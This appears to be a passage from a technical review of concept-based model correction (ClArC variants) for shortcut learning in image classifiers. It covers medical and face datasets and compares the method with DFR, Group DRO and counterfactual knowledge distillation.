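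For unaltered photographs, the table gives the share of the network's errors that P-ClArC corrected and the share of correct answers that it turned into errors.

| Layer | Men: errors corrected | Men: correct answers lost | Women: errors corrected | Women: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

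The share of wrong answers that P-ClArC corrected was larger than the share of correct answers it made wrong, but overall accuracy still fell because the network had far more correct answers. Suppose the network made 60 errors among 1,000 men and 60 among 1,000 women. At layer 10, the correction would fix about five errors and cause about four among the men, and fix about two and cause about eight among the women. Accuracy would fall by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, and the women would account for all of the net loss.

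The method can correct many errors without removing the right feature. Correction rates were mostly highest at the input layer, where the CAV did not represent collars. Adding the CAV there made a prediction of "male" less likely, although adding a collar should have made it more likely.

The individual examples are mixed as well. Some men whom the network had classified correctly were classified as "female" once it could no longer use the collar, as one would expect if the correction worked. Many of the changed predictions for women were for photographs that were already difficult to classify, such as those of small children. In one case, a woman was classified correctly after the projection suppressed a pearl necklace that the CAV had misidentified as a collar.

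The CAV did not transfer well from men to women. When a woman wore a collar, the CAV located it less precisely, and the projection did not reliably reduce its relevance. In one example, the collar's relevance increased, while the projection mainly affected the eyes and hairline. The CAV also responded to the shape of one woman's long hair as if it were a collar. Anders and colleagues attribute these problems to the images chosen for the CAV rather than to the projection. Those images included no women with collars because there were too few such photographs.

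This is a serious limitation for fairness, because a network that treats collars as evidence that a person is male is most likely to misclassify women who wear them, and the correction was least reliable for these women. The most direct test would be to compare their error rates before and after the correction, but the results are broken down only by gender.

### A loop of finding, locating, correcting and re-checking

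Both experiments corrected one known artifact. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combined the steps into a loop that a developer can repeat until finding no more shortcuts. They tested it with VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC 2019 and on Bone Age, the set of children's hand X-rays.

The first step is to find a shortcut, either with SpRAy or with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP follows the relevance that passes through a single neuron and collects the images in which that neuron mattered most, so that a person can see what the neuron responds to. In ISIC, the researchers found that the networks used plasters, rulers and skin markers.

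In Bone Age, CRP revealed a less obvious shortcut. Radiographers place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark it as the left. Hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter. SpRAy produced no cluster for this artifact, which is a reason to use both methods.

The second step labels the affected images, computes a CAV $h$ with a linear classifier and locates the artifact in each image. To do this, Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching number in the CAV:

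$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

They use the result as the starting relevance for LRP. If an image has activations (2, 3) and the CAV is (0, 1), the starting relevance is (0, 3), so the map shows only the pixels that contributed to the second activation. A threshold turns the map into a mask. The mask can replace a hand-drawn one in corrections that need one, and it can also be used to cut out the artifact and paste it into other images.

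The third step corrects the model. The researchers compared P-ClArC and A-ClArC with two methods that use masks, Right for the Right Reasons and Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP). CDEP, the penalty from *Interpretations are useful*, limits how much the masked region contributes to the output. The researchers fine-tuned only the last fully connected layers, for ten epochs.

In the fourth step, they measured accuracy on the original test images and on the same images with the artifact pasted in, along with the artifact's share of the relevance. Each accuracy column in the table lists the result for the original images first, then the result with the pasted artifact. All figures are percentages.

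| Network and correction | Plaster: accuracy | Plaster: relevance | Letter "L": accuracy | Letter "L": relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | | | | |
| None | 80.1 / 71.5 | 45.5 | 78.6 / 62.2 | 29.6 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 78.0 / 74.4 | 14.3 | 78.5 / 65.7 | 9.6 |
| CDEP | 80.2 / 72.3 | 23.7 | 78.7 / 63.9 | 21.4 |
| P-ClArC | 80.3 / 73.0 | 41.9 | 78.7 / 62.6 | 29.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.4 / 73.1 | 42.8 | 78.1 / 64.2 | 29.9 |
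| **ResNet-18** | | | | |
| None | 83.3 / 76.8 | 33.1 | 75.9 / 66.6 | 23.3 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 83.4 / 77.1 | 30.3 | 75.6 / 68.9 | 16.4 |
| CDEP | 81.5 / 77.5 | 25.4 | 74.9 / 66.6 | 19.6 |
| P-ClArC | 82.5 / 75.9 | 32.0 | 76.1 / 67.7 | 21.4 |
| A-ClArC | 81.1 / 76.2 | 32.9 | 76.1 / 74.4 | 21.4 |
| **EfficientNet-B0** | | | | |
| None | 85.4 / 80.1 | 45.6 | 78.1 / 73.6 | 35.1 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 84.6 / 80.1 | 34.5 | 78.0 / 74.3 | 24.0 |
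| P-ClArC | 85.5 / 80.4 | 41.3 | 77.9 / 74.0 | 31.1 |
| A-ClArC | 84.9 / 80.1 | 45.7 | 77.7 / 72.9 | 35.3 |

ClArC did little to reduce the effect of the plasters. Pasting them into the images lowered the uncorrected networks' accuracy by between 5.3 and 8.6 percentage points, and neither ClArC method recovered more than a fifth of that loss in any network. In ResNet-18, both methods made accuracy slightly worse. The corrected networks also assigned the plasters nearly as much relevance as before. The only large improvement was for the letter "L" in ResNet-18, where A-ClArC raised accuracy from 66.6 to 74.4 per cent, close to the result on the original X-rays.

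Right for the Right Reasons reduced the relevance of both artifacts in all three networks, and Pahde and colleagues call its results the most consistent. They suggest that ClArC left the relevance almost unchanged because it does not directly penalise the use of the artifact. The comparison did not include RR-ClArC, which does penalise it directly.

The test probably understates what a better version of ClArC could do. The CAVs came from linear classifiers, which can be far from the artifact's true direction, and only the networks' last layers could change. The accuracy figures also understate the plasters' effect. Roughly half of the ISIC images show ordinary moles, and pasting a plaster onto one of these helps a network that uses the shortcut classify it correctly, which partly offsets the errors plasters cause on other lesions.

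The researchers also planted the words "Clever Hans" in some images of one class, which had a much stronger effect. VGG16's accuracy on ISIC images with the text fell to 19.1 per cent, and only Right for the Right Reasons raised it noticeably, to 32.4 per cent. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the signal was too strong for the network to learn an alternative by changing its last layers. A-ClArC did better in EfficientNet-B0, raising accuracy from 30.2 to 79.4 per cent. P-ClArC did not improve accuracy on ISIC images with the text in any of the three networks.

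### Correcting three artifacts in succession

To test the full loop, Pahde and colleagues used Right for the Right Reasons to correct VGG16 for skin markers, then plasters, then rulers. In each round, they kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn a shortcut. The experiment therefore supports the loop but does not test ClArC as its correction step.

Each cell for an artifact gives its share of the relevance, followed by accuracy when it is pasted into the test images.

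| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Plaster | Ruler | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 71.8 | 45.5 / 71.5 | 24.2 / 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 / 72.2 | 35.0 / 72.6 | 21.3 / 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Skin marker, plaster | 12.8 / 72.3 | 16.8 / 74.6 | 16.8 / 68.6 | 79.7 |
| All three | 14.6 / 72.4 | 15.7 / 74.5 | 8.5 / 71.8 | 79.9 |

Correcting for skin markers also reduced the relevance of plasters by about ten points, probably because the network used some of the same features for both. After the second round, the plaster images no longer formed an isolated cluster in the SpRAy plot. The researchers found no new shortcuts, but they warn that retraining more of the network might introduce some.

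The relevance fell much more than the errors did. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points with a pasted skin marker and by about 3 points each with plasters and rulers. All three accuracies were still 5 to 8 points below accuracy on the original images. Some of that gap may come from artifacts covering the lesions.

### Four kinds of medical data

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the loop to other types of medical data and makes it easier to label the affected samples. It covers four datasets, each with one planted artifact, and three of them also contain naturally occurring artifacts.

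| Dataset | Task | Natural artifacts | Planted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, 25,331 images | Eight types of skin lesion | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tube, mostly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemaker, mostly with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
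| PTB-XL, 21,837 electrocardiograms | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Static noise in 50% of cases with thickened heart muscle |

The researchers trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on the images, and a one-dimensional version of ResNet50 on the electrocardiograms. They found all the artifacts in the table, but no single method revealed every one. SpRAy isolated the images with rulers, plasters and pacemakers when applied to a hidden layer, but the ruler images did not form a cluster when it used relevance at the input. The static noise was so common in its class that it looked like normal behaviour instead of an outlier. A related method, which groups the examples in a class by the typical ways the model reaches its prediction, showed the noise clearly.

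Once a few affected samples are known, the procedure uses them to find more. It computes a CAV and gives every sample a score, the dot product of the CAV and the sample's activations. A person checks the unlabelled samples with the highest scores and corrects their labels. The procedure then computes a new CAV and repeats. The person sees the most likely candidates first, so they do not have to check the whole dataset.

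In VGG16 and ResNet50, the scores almost perfectly separated images with plasters from images without them, with an AUC of 1.0 on test images at every layer measured. Pacemakers were harder to detect. At the fourth convolutional layer of VGG16, the AUC was 0.70 and the average precision, which drops when images without a pacemaker rank near the top, was only 0.16. At the tenth layer, these rose to 0.98 and 0.87. The vision transformer reached an AUC of 0.86 and an average precision of 0.47.

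The rankings also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Among the images labelled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, those with the highest scores contained one. Such mistakes would also distort the CAV.

The study measured the corrections only on the planted artifacts, so it does not show whether they would work on plasters or pacemakers. The uncorrected networks depended heavily on the planted artifacts. VGG16's accuracy on skin lesions, for instance, fell from 85 to 25 per cent when every test image contained the black circle. The electrocardiogram network predicts 23 conditions, so its overall accuracy fell only from 96 to 94 per cent, even though it now reported thickened heart muscle in 43 per cent of the recordings from people without the condition, compared with almost none before.

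R-ClArC applied the projection to samples in which the CAV detected the artifact. The table lists ResNet50's accuracy before and after this correction, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact.

| Planted artifact | Before correction | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin lesions | 87% / 28% | 87% / 60% |
| Timestamp, endoscopy | 97% / 60% | 97% / 92% |
| Brightness, chest X-rays | 81% / 42% | 81% / 76% |

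R-ClArC recovered about half to nearly nine tenths of the lost accuracy and left the results on clean images unchanged. This is a better balance than in most tests in *Reactive Model Correction*.

RR-ClArC did better still in ResNet50. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, it gave the best results on all three image datasets, and accuracy with the artifact came close to accuracy on clean images. The ranking was different in other networks:

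- In VGG16, Right for the Right Reasons worked best against the timestamp, which is easy to mask. RR-ClArC was best against brightness, where P-ClArC drastically reduced accuracy on clean X-rays.
- P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the black circle in VGG16 more than any other method, yet accuracy with the circle remained poor. The study attributes this to the lack of retraining.
- In the vision transformer, Right for the Right Reasons reduced reliance on the artifacts to some extent. RR-ClArC achieved the lowest sensitivity to the CAV.
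- On the electrocardiograms, all the methods raised accuracy with the noise and reduced the false alarms, and the ClArC methods did so most.

### Removing the affected images instead

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives an idea of what data cleaning can achieve without ClArC on the coloured patches in ISIC. It trained a vision-language model on unlabelled nature photographs to describe images by short phrases that distinguish them from other images. When applied to 29,967 ISIC images, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without having been given any information about the patches.

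The researchers grouped similar phrases and chose the ten groups that best identified images from a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. This choice relied on labels showing which images belonged to the collection, so the cleaning was not entirely free of artifact labels. They then removed the 6,463 training images that matched these phrases most strongly. Of the removed images, 95.5 per cent came from the collection. They made up 83.4 per cent of the collection's images, which implies that about 1,200 remained in the training data.

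Their linear classifier took an image's similarity to each phrase as input. They retrained it on the remaining images and tested it on malignant lesions that it classified correctly without a patch. Inserting a patch made it misclassify 74.9 per cent of these lesions before the cleaning and 59.9 per cent afterwards.

The cleaned classifier therefore still missed three in five of the cancers it would have recognised without the patch. One likely reason is that some affected images remained in the training data. Another is a lack of malignant training images with a patch, which Nauta and colleagues suggested as an explanation for their own retrained classifier's errors. By the same measure, patches made their original classifier miss at least 78 per cent of the malignant lesions it had recognised, and the retrained one at least 39 per cent. The two studies used different classifiers and test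 images, so we cannot tell from these figures which kind of cleaning works better.

Xiang and colleagues did not compare their method with ClArC. Their result is not directly comparable with the plaster figures from *Reveal to Revise*, because those are averages over all types of lesion.

### Clinical and commercial use

No known report describes a hospital or company using ClArC to correct a deployed model. The medical experiments all use archived datasets, and none follows patients or measures the effect on doctors' decisions. The code and artifact labels released with *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* would help a developer repeat the work, but a clinical test for plasters would need real photographs of malignant lesions with a plaster beside them.

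## Comparison with other corrections when data are scarce

ClArC's own developers have run most of the tests so far, comparing it mainly with closely related methods. This is typical of the field. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers use different terms for the same problem, often work in isolation and rarely compare their methods with relevant competing ones.

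In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three corrections from outside the ClArC family. They deliberately chose hard conditions, like those in much medical work, with few images and very few in which the artifact pointed to the wrong class.

### Three other ways to correct a model

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, retrains only the last layer of a network. It assumes that the earlier layers already represent the valid feature and that the last layer gives the artifact too much weight. The retraining set contains equally many images from each group, so the artifact no longer predicts the class. The smallest group limits the size of this set. If that group has eight images, four groups provide only 32.

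Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses all the training images but concentrates on the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $L_g$ the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm trains on every group and gives more influence to those whose loss has been high. It also adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant. This term is about $0.35C$ for a group of eight images and $0.05C$ for a group of 392, so it gives the smaller group more influence. A large network can still memorise eight images, so Group DRO also needs a strong penalty on large weights.

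Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, creates new training images called counterfactuals. An algorithm makes each one by changing an existing image just enough to change the classifier's answer. Suppose a network's smile predictions depend partly on a watermark. To change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the algorithm may make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. A teacher, either a person or another model, then labels the image "not smiling", and CFKD adds it to the training data. The original data contained hardly any images of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark.

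If the mouth did change, the teacher accepts the new class. Delzer and Bender discard these images because they mostly belong to groups that are already large. The share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, called feedback accuracy, measures how closely the network agrees with the teacher. CFKD uses it to choose the best version of the network and therefore needs no artifact labels.

### Nine networks trained on few images

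Delzer and Bender used the same five datasets as in their test of SpRAy. Four of them have a symmetric version, in which both classes contain a small group of exceptions, and an asymmetric version, in which only one class does. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in the smallest groups. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images and a weaker, natural correlation, which the researchers left unchanged.

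For each of these nine datasets, they trained one ResNet-18 from random starting weights and applied every correction to that network. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99 per cent of the validation images correctly. On a test set with 1,700 images in each group, its accuracy was 55.3 per cent overall and 9.2 per cent in the worst group. It had classified all the training images correctly, so it had evidently memorised the exceptions.

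Each cell below shows the average group accuracy, then the worst group accuracy, on the test images in per cent. All methods except CFKD had the true artifact labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
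| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
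| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

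CFKD has the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. CFKD leads RR-ClArC by about five points in average group accuracy and about three in worst group accuracy. Group DRO does as well as P-ClArC in worst group accuracy.

P-ClArC and Group DRO were the only methods that raised average group accuracy in every case. But P-ClArC's gains were often modest, with a median of 6.2 points and a range from 0.9 on asymmetric CelebA Blond to 27.5 on symmetric Squares.

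RR-ClArC gained more on average but was less dependable. On symmetric Camelyon17, it raised average group accuracy from 55.3 to 81.3 per cent, the best result for that dataset. On the asymmetric version, average group accuracy barely changed, at 75.1 against 75.4 per cent. Accuracy in the worst group rose by about 13 points there, so accuracy in the other groups must have fallen by about as much in total.

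CFKD also failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals but could not find the cause. The images looked plausible, and judging whether a changed patch of tissue still shows cancer takes a pathologist's training.

These accuracies do not isolate the effect of the shortcut, because a network trained on 800 images may misclassify tissue or faces for many other reasons. The effect is easier to see in Squares, where two brightness values determine almost everything about an image, so the researchers could plot the network's output for every combination. A network without the shortcut would separate dark squares from bright ones with a straight line, regardless of the background. The uncorrected network for the symmetric version instead separated images mostly by the brightness of the background.

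P-ClArC moved the boundary part of the way toward the ideal line without reducing accuracy in the large groups. RR-ClArC brought the boundary close to that line in the asymmetric version. Group DRO recovered about half of the exceptions in the symmetric version, but it made the boundary irregular and reduced accuracy in the large groups. The plots and the table both show that the two ClArC methods removed part of the shortcut, but much of it remained in the symmetric version.

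### Choosing a model with two validation images

Every method has settings to choose, such as the layer or the penalty strength. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two validation images in a group, that group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so one image shifts the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

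This makes lucky choices likely. For P-ClArC, the search covered 13 positions in the network, two types of CAV, two classes to compute it from and three ways of pooling the activations, or at most 156 combinations. Suppose each resulting network still relies on the shortcut and gets only 40 per cent of the exceptions right. In a symmetric dataset, its chance of classifying all four exceptions in the validation set correctly is $0.4^4$, or 2.6 per cent. If the networks' errors were independent, about four of the 156 would look free of the shortcut by chance.

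On Follicles, a CAV from an SVM did best on the validation images, and the network corrected with it reached 76.6 per cent on the test set. A pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1 per cent. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the best position for the projection was layer 6, but layer 1 did best on the validation images.

RR-ClArC has more settings than P-ClArC, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. Small changes in these settings could change the result drastically, and values that worked on one dataset often failed on another, even when the two were versions of the same data. Delzer and Bender therefore doubt how reproducible RR-ClArC's results are. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to choose, which probably made Group DRO's results steadier.

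The search also took a long time for RR-ClArC. An epoch took 10 to 100 per cent longer than in ordinary training, and some runs needed more than 200 epochs. P-ClArC computed its CAV in seconds and finished fine-tuning within 25 epochs, usually in one or two minutes. CFKD required too much computation for a full search, so the researchers largely kept its standard settings.

### Which layer to correct

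The original ClArC papers often applied the correction late in the network. In this comparison, P-ClArC worked best on Squares right after the first convolutional layer, which makes sense for an artifact as simple as background brightness. Gender, the artifact in CelebA Blond, is far more complex, but the best positions there were layers 4 and 6, and the last two or three positions were among the worst.

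Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe a process that could contribute to this. They run a classifier on two versions of an image, one with a visual cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without it, and measure how much of the cue's effect disappears:

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

In this formula, $z(x)$ is the original class score, $z(x')$ is the score without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If removing the cue from the image lowers the score from 5 to 2, and the replacement lowers it only to 4.4, $W_l$ is 0.2.

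In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the cue's trace first spread to other locations, and $W_l$ fell later. Beyond that point, replacing the activations at the original location no longer undid the cue's effect. Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the final answer without removing the accumulated dependence on the cue. Their result does not apply directly to ClArC, because a CAV projection can act at every location in the image and so can reach information that has spread, as long as that information still lies along the CAV.

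### Results with labels from SpRAy

True artifact labels are seldom available outside experiments. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the corrections with SpRAy labels on the five datasets where SpRAy had produced usable ones. The table lists average group accuracy with true labels first, then with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
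| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

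With the SpRAy labels, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both lost a little over three points on average, but RR-ClArC's results varied much more. It lost 11.7 points on CelebA Smiling and 11.0 on Follicles, where the corrected network was worse than the uncorrected one. P-ClArC still improved all five networks and beat RR-ClArC on three of them.

Wrong labels can distort the CAV and mislead the choice of settings. On CelebA Smiling, where most of SpRAy's labels in one small group were wrong, the choice of settings was the decisive problem for RR-ClArC. Delzer and Bender looked at the 20 networks with the best validation results and found that the one ranked twelfth would have done about as well on the test set as the best network with true labels. The labels had therefore been good enough for an effective correction, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to pick a different network.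 On Follicles, validation and test results were so weakly related that choosing at random would have worked about as well.

RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, but better labels cannot explain this because only about three of the 1,000 SpRAy labels were wrong. Chance in the choice of settings can evidently shift a result by several points, and many of the gaps between methods in the main table are no larger.

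### What each method was given

The original P-ClArC involves no training, but for this comparison Delzer and Bender inserted the projection and then fine-tuned the layers after it. The results do not show how much each step contributed to the improvement. A developer who uses P-ClArC without training should not expect the same gains.

DFR had a serious handicap. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused 32 training images to avoid giving one method extra data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly. When the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the slope of the usual loss is only 0.01, so retraining on that image moves the weights almost no distance away from the shortcut. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had classified only 81.6 per cent of them correctly.

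DFR's score also depends on the details of its set-up. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, reports an average group accuracy of 71.9 per cent for DFR on symmetric Camelyon17, compared with 63.2 per cent here. The uncorrected score is 55.3 per cent in both. Group DRO was also at some disadvantage, because people normally use it to train a network from the start, and here it was applied to one that already fitted nearly all its training images.

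CFKD had no artifact labels, but it used information that the other methods lacked. This came from a teacher, a second network trained on a version of the data in which all groups were the same size. The teacher judged four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, about 4,000 in total. A doctor doing this instead would make four times as many judgements as in giving each of the 1,000 images an artifact label. The teacher's judgements also guided the choice of network, which probably helped CFKD avoid the problem with two validation images per group.

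The earlier paper tested other teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation. A human teacher and an automatic check of which pixels had changed both improved the network, though less than the second network did. With a teacher that answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance. The improvement therefore depends on the teacher's judgements and not only on the extra images. The quality of the counterfactuals also matters. When the researchers replaced their image-changing algorithm with an older one, ACE, average group accuracy on symmetric Squares stayed at 51.1 per cent instead of rising to 94.5.

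The comparison is not fully independent of CFKD or ClArC. Bender developed CFKD, and both Delzer and Bender work in the Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin, the university where ClArC partly originated. Christopher Anders, the first author of the original ClArC paper, also co-wrote the first CFKD paper. The comparison leaves out A-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender considered too similar to P-ClArC, and R-ClArC, which they considered too recent.

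Delzer and Bender trained only one network per dataset and give no error ranges for the comparison. On Follicles, the smallest group had at most 24 images left for testing, so each image accounts for at least four percentage points of that group's accuracy. They advise reading the results as practical trends rather than a definitive ranking.

### More data and larger models

The earlier paper also varied the size of the dataset and the strength of the correlation on Squares and CelebA Smiling. RR-ClArC and DFR did poorly with few images and improved quickly with more, but CFKD stayed ahead. As the correlation grew stronger, RR-ClArC and DFR got much worse. When every image in one class had the artifact and none in the other did, neither method could run. RR-ClArC needs at least one class that contains images with and without the artifact to compute an accurate CAV, whereas CFKD can create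 the missing images.

CFKD also improved networks trained on data with no correlation between the artifact and the class. Its inventors suggest that it removed other, unknown shortcuts. The teacher may also have passed on general knowledge about the task. Either way, part of CFKD's lead in average group accuracy may have nothing to do with the artifact. The same caution applies to RR-ClArC, which made similar gains on such data after an extensive search for good settings.

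DFR looks much better when there are more exceptions. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested it on standard benchmarks with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On the full CelebA task of recognising blond hair, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8 to 89.9 per cent, and Group DRO raised it to 87.6. In Delzer and Bender's small versions of the same task, neither method raised it by more than 2.4 points. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, but the size of the smallest group probably explains a lot of it.

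Another of Alavi's experiments resembles their conditions more closely. Alavi planted four artifacts in pictures of cats and dogs and trained a network from scratch. The groups in which all or most of the artifacts were misleading had almost no training images. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.6 per cent and Group DRO 34.4 per cent, while a method that edits the artifacts in the images reached 71.3 per cent. Alavi did not test ClArC in this experiment, so its advantage over DFR and Group DRO is established only for small datasets.

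A larger pretrained model can reduce the problem before any correction. On symmetric Camelyon17, a simple classifier on top of UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, started at 70.6 per cent, compared with 55.3 for the ResNet-18. DFR raised UNI's score to 73.6 per cent and CFKD raised it to 75.2. After CFKD, however, the smaller ResNet-18 scored higher, at 78.7 per cent. The researchers did not try ClArC on UNI.

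### Several shortcuts at once

Each of these datasets has one designated artifact, but skin photographs can contain several, such as plasters, rulers and pen marks. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut often increases its errors on another.

Li and colleagues' dataset UrbanCars shows city cars and country cars on a city or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside the car. The background and the object each match the car in 95 per cent of the training images. Both match in 90.25 per cent, and both are misleading in 0.25 per cent. Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects this last group. Li and colleagues also measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is misleading and when only the object is. A correction can reduce one of these drops and increase the other.

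They found a natural example in ImageNet that SpRAy had also detected, the watermark of Chinese characters on pictures of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, lost only 6.2 points overall, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 34 points, so it used the watermark too.

They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a common way to make networks rely less on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But across all classes, the watermark did less damage to this network than to the ordinary one, so whether its shortcut was stronger depends on the measure.

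Alavi's theory explains how correcting one shortcut can cause new errors even if the model relies on the others no more than before. In a simplified linear model, each feature contributes evidence according to how often it agrees with the class. A feature that agrees with probability $\rho$ contributes $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The model classifies an image correctly if its margin is positive:

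$$M = s_{\text{valid}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

The sums run over the artifacts that the model still uses. Suppose the appearance of a lesion agrees with the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time, which gives 2.20, and a plaster and a ruler each agree 95 per cent of the time, which gives 2.94. Take a benign mole with a plaster, which points to benign, and a ruler, which points to malignant. The two artifacts cancel, so the margin is 2.20 and the model is right. A correction that removes only the plaster's influence leaves nothing to offset the ruler's, so the margin falls to 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 and the model calls the mole malignant.

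For an image in which both artifacts are misleading, the same correction raises the margin from −3.68 to −0.74, so the model still misclassifies it. Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralising more shortcuts never lowers worst group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for other groups. A developer who looks only at worst group accuracy would therefore miss the new errors. The proof also implies that some shortcuts can safely stay, as long as the valid feature outweighs them combined.

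Experiments with real photographs fit this account. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second artifact. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with the background neutralised and to 85.8 per cent with the watermark neutralised. It reached 98.2 per cent when Alavi neutralised both. A vision transformer showed the same pattern.

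The losses were much larger with eight planted artifacts in the pictures of cats and dogs. Neutralising four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only artifacts from the other four were misleading.

Alavi neutralised artifacts by editing the images, but the arithmetic in the example should also apply to ClArC. An exact P-ClArC projection removes one artifact's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Fine-tuning with RR-ClArC could even increase the weight on a second artifact, because the penalty covers only the directions it is given. In UrbanCars, Alavi saw one gap close and the other widen with Just Train Twice. This method trains a second model with extra weight on the images that the first one got wrong.

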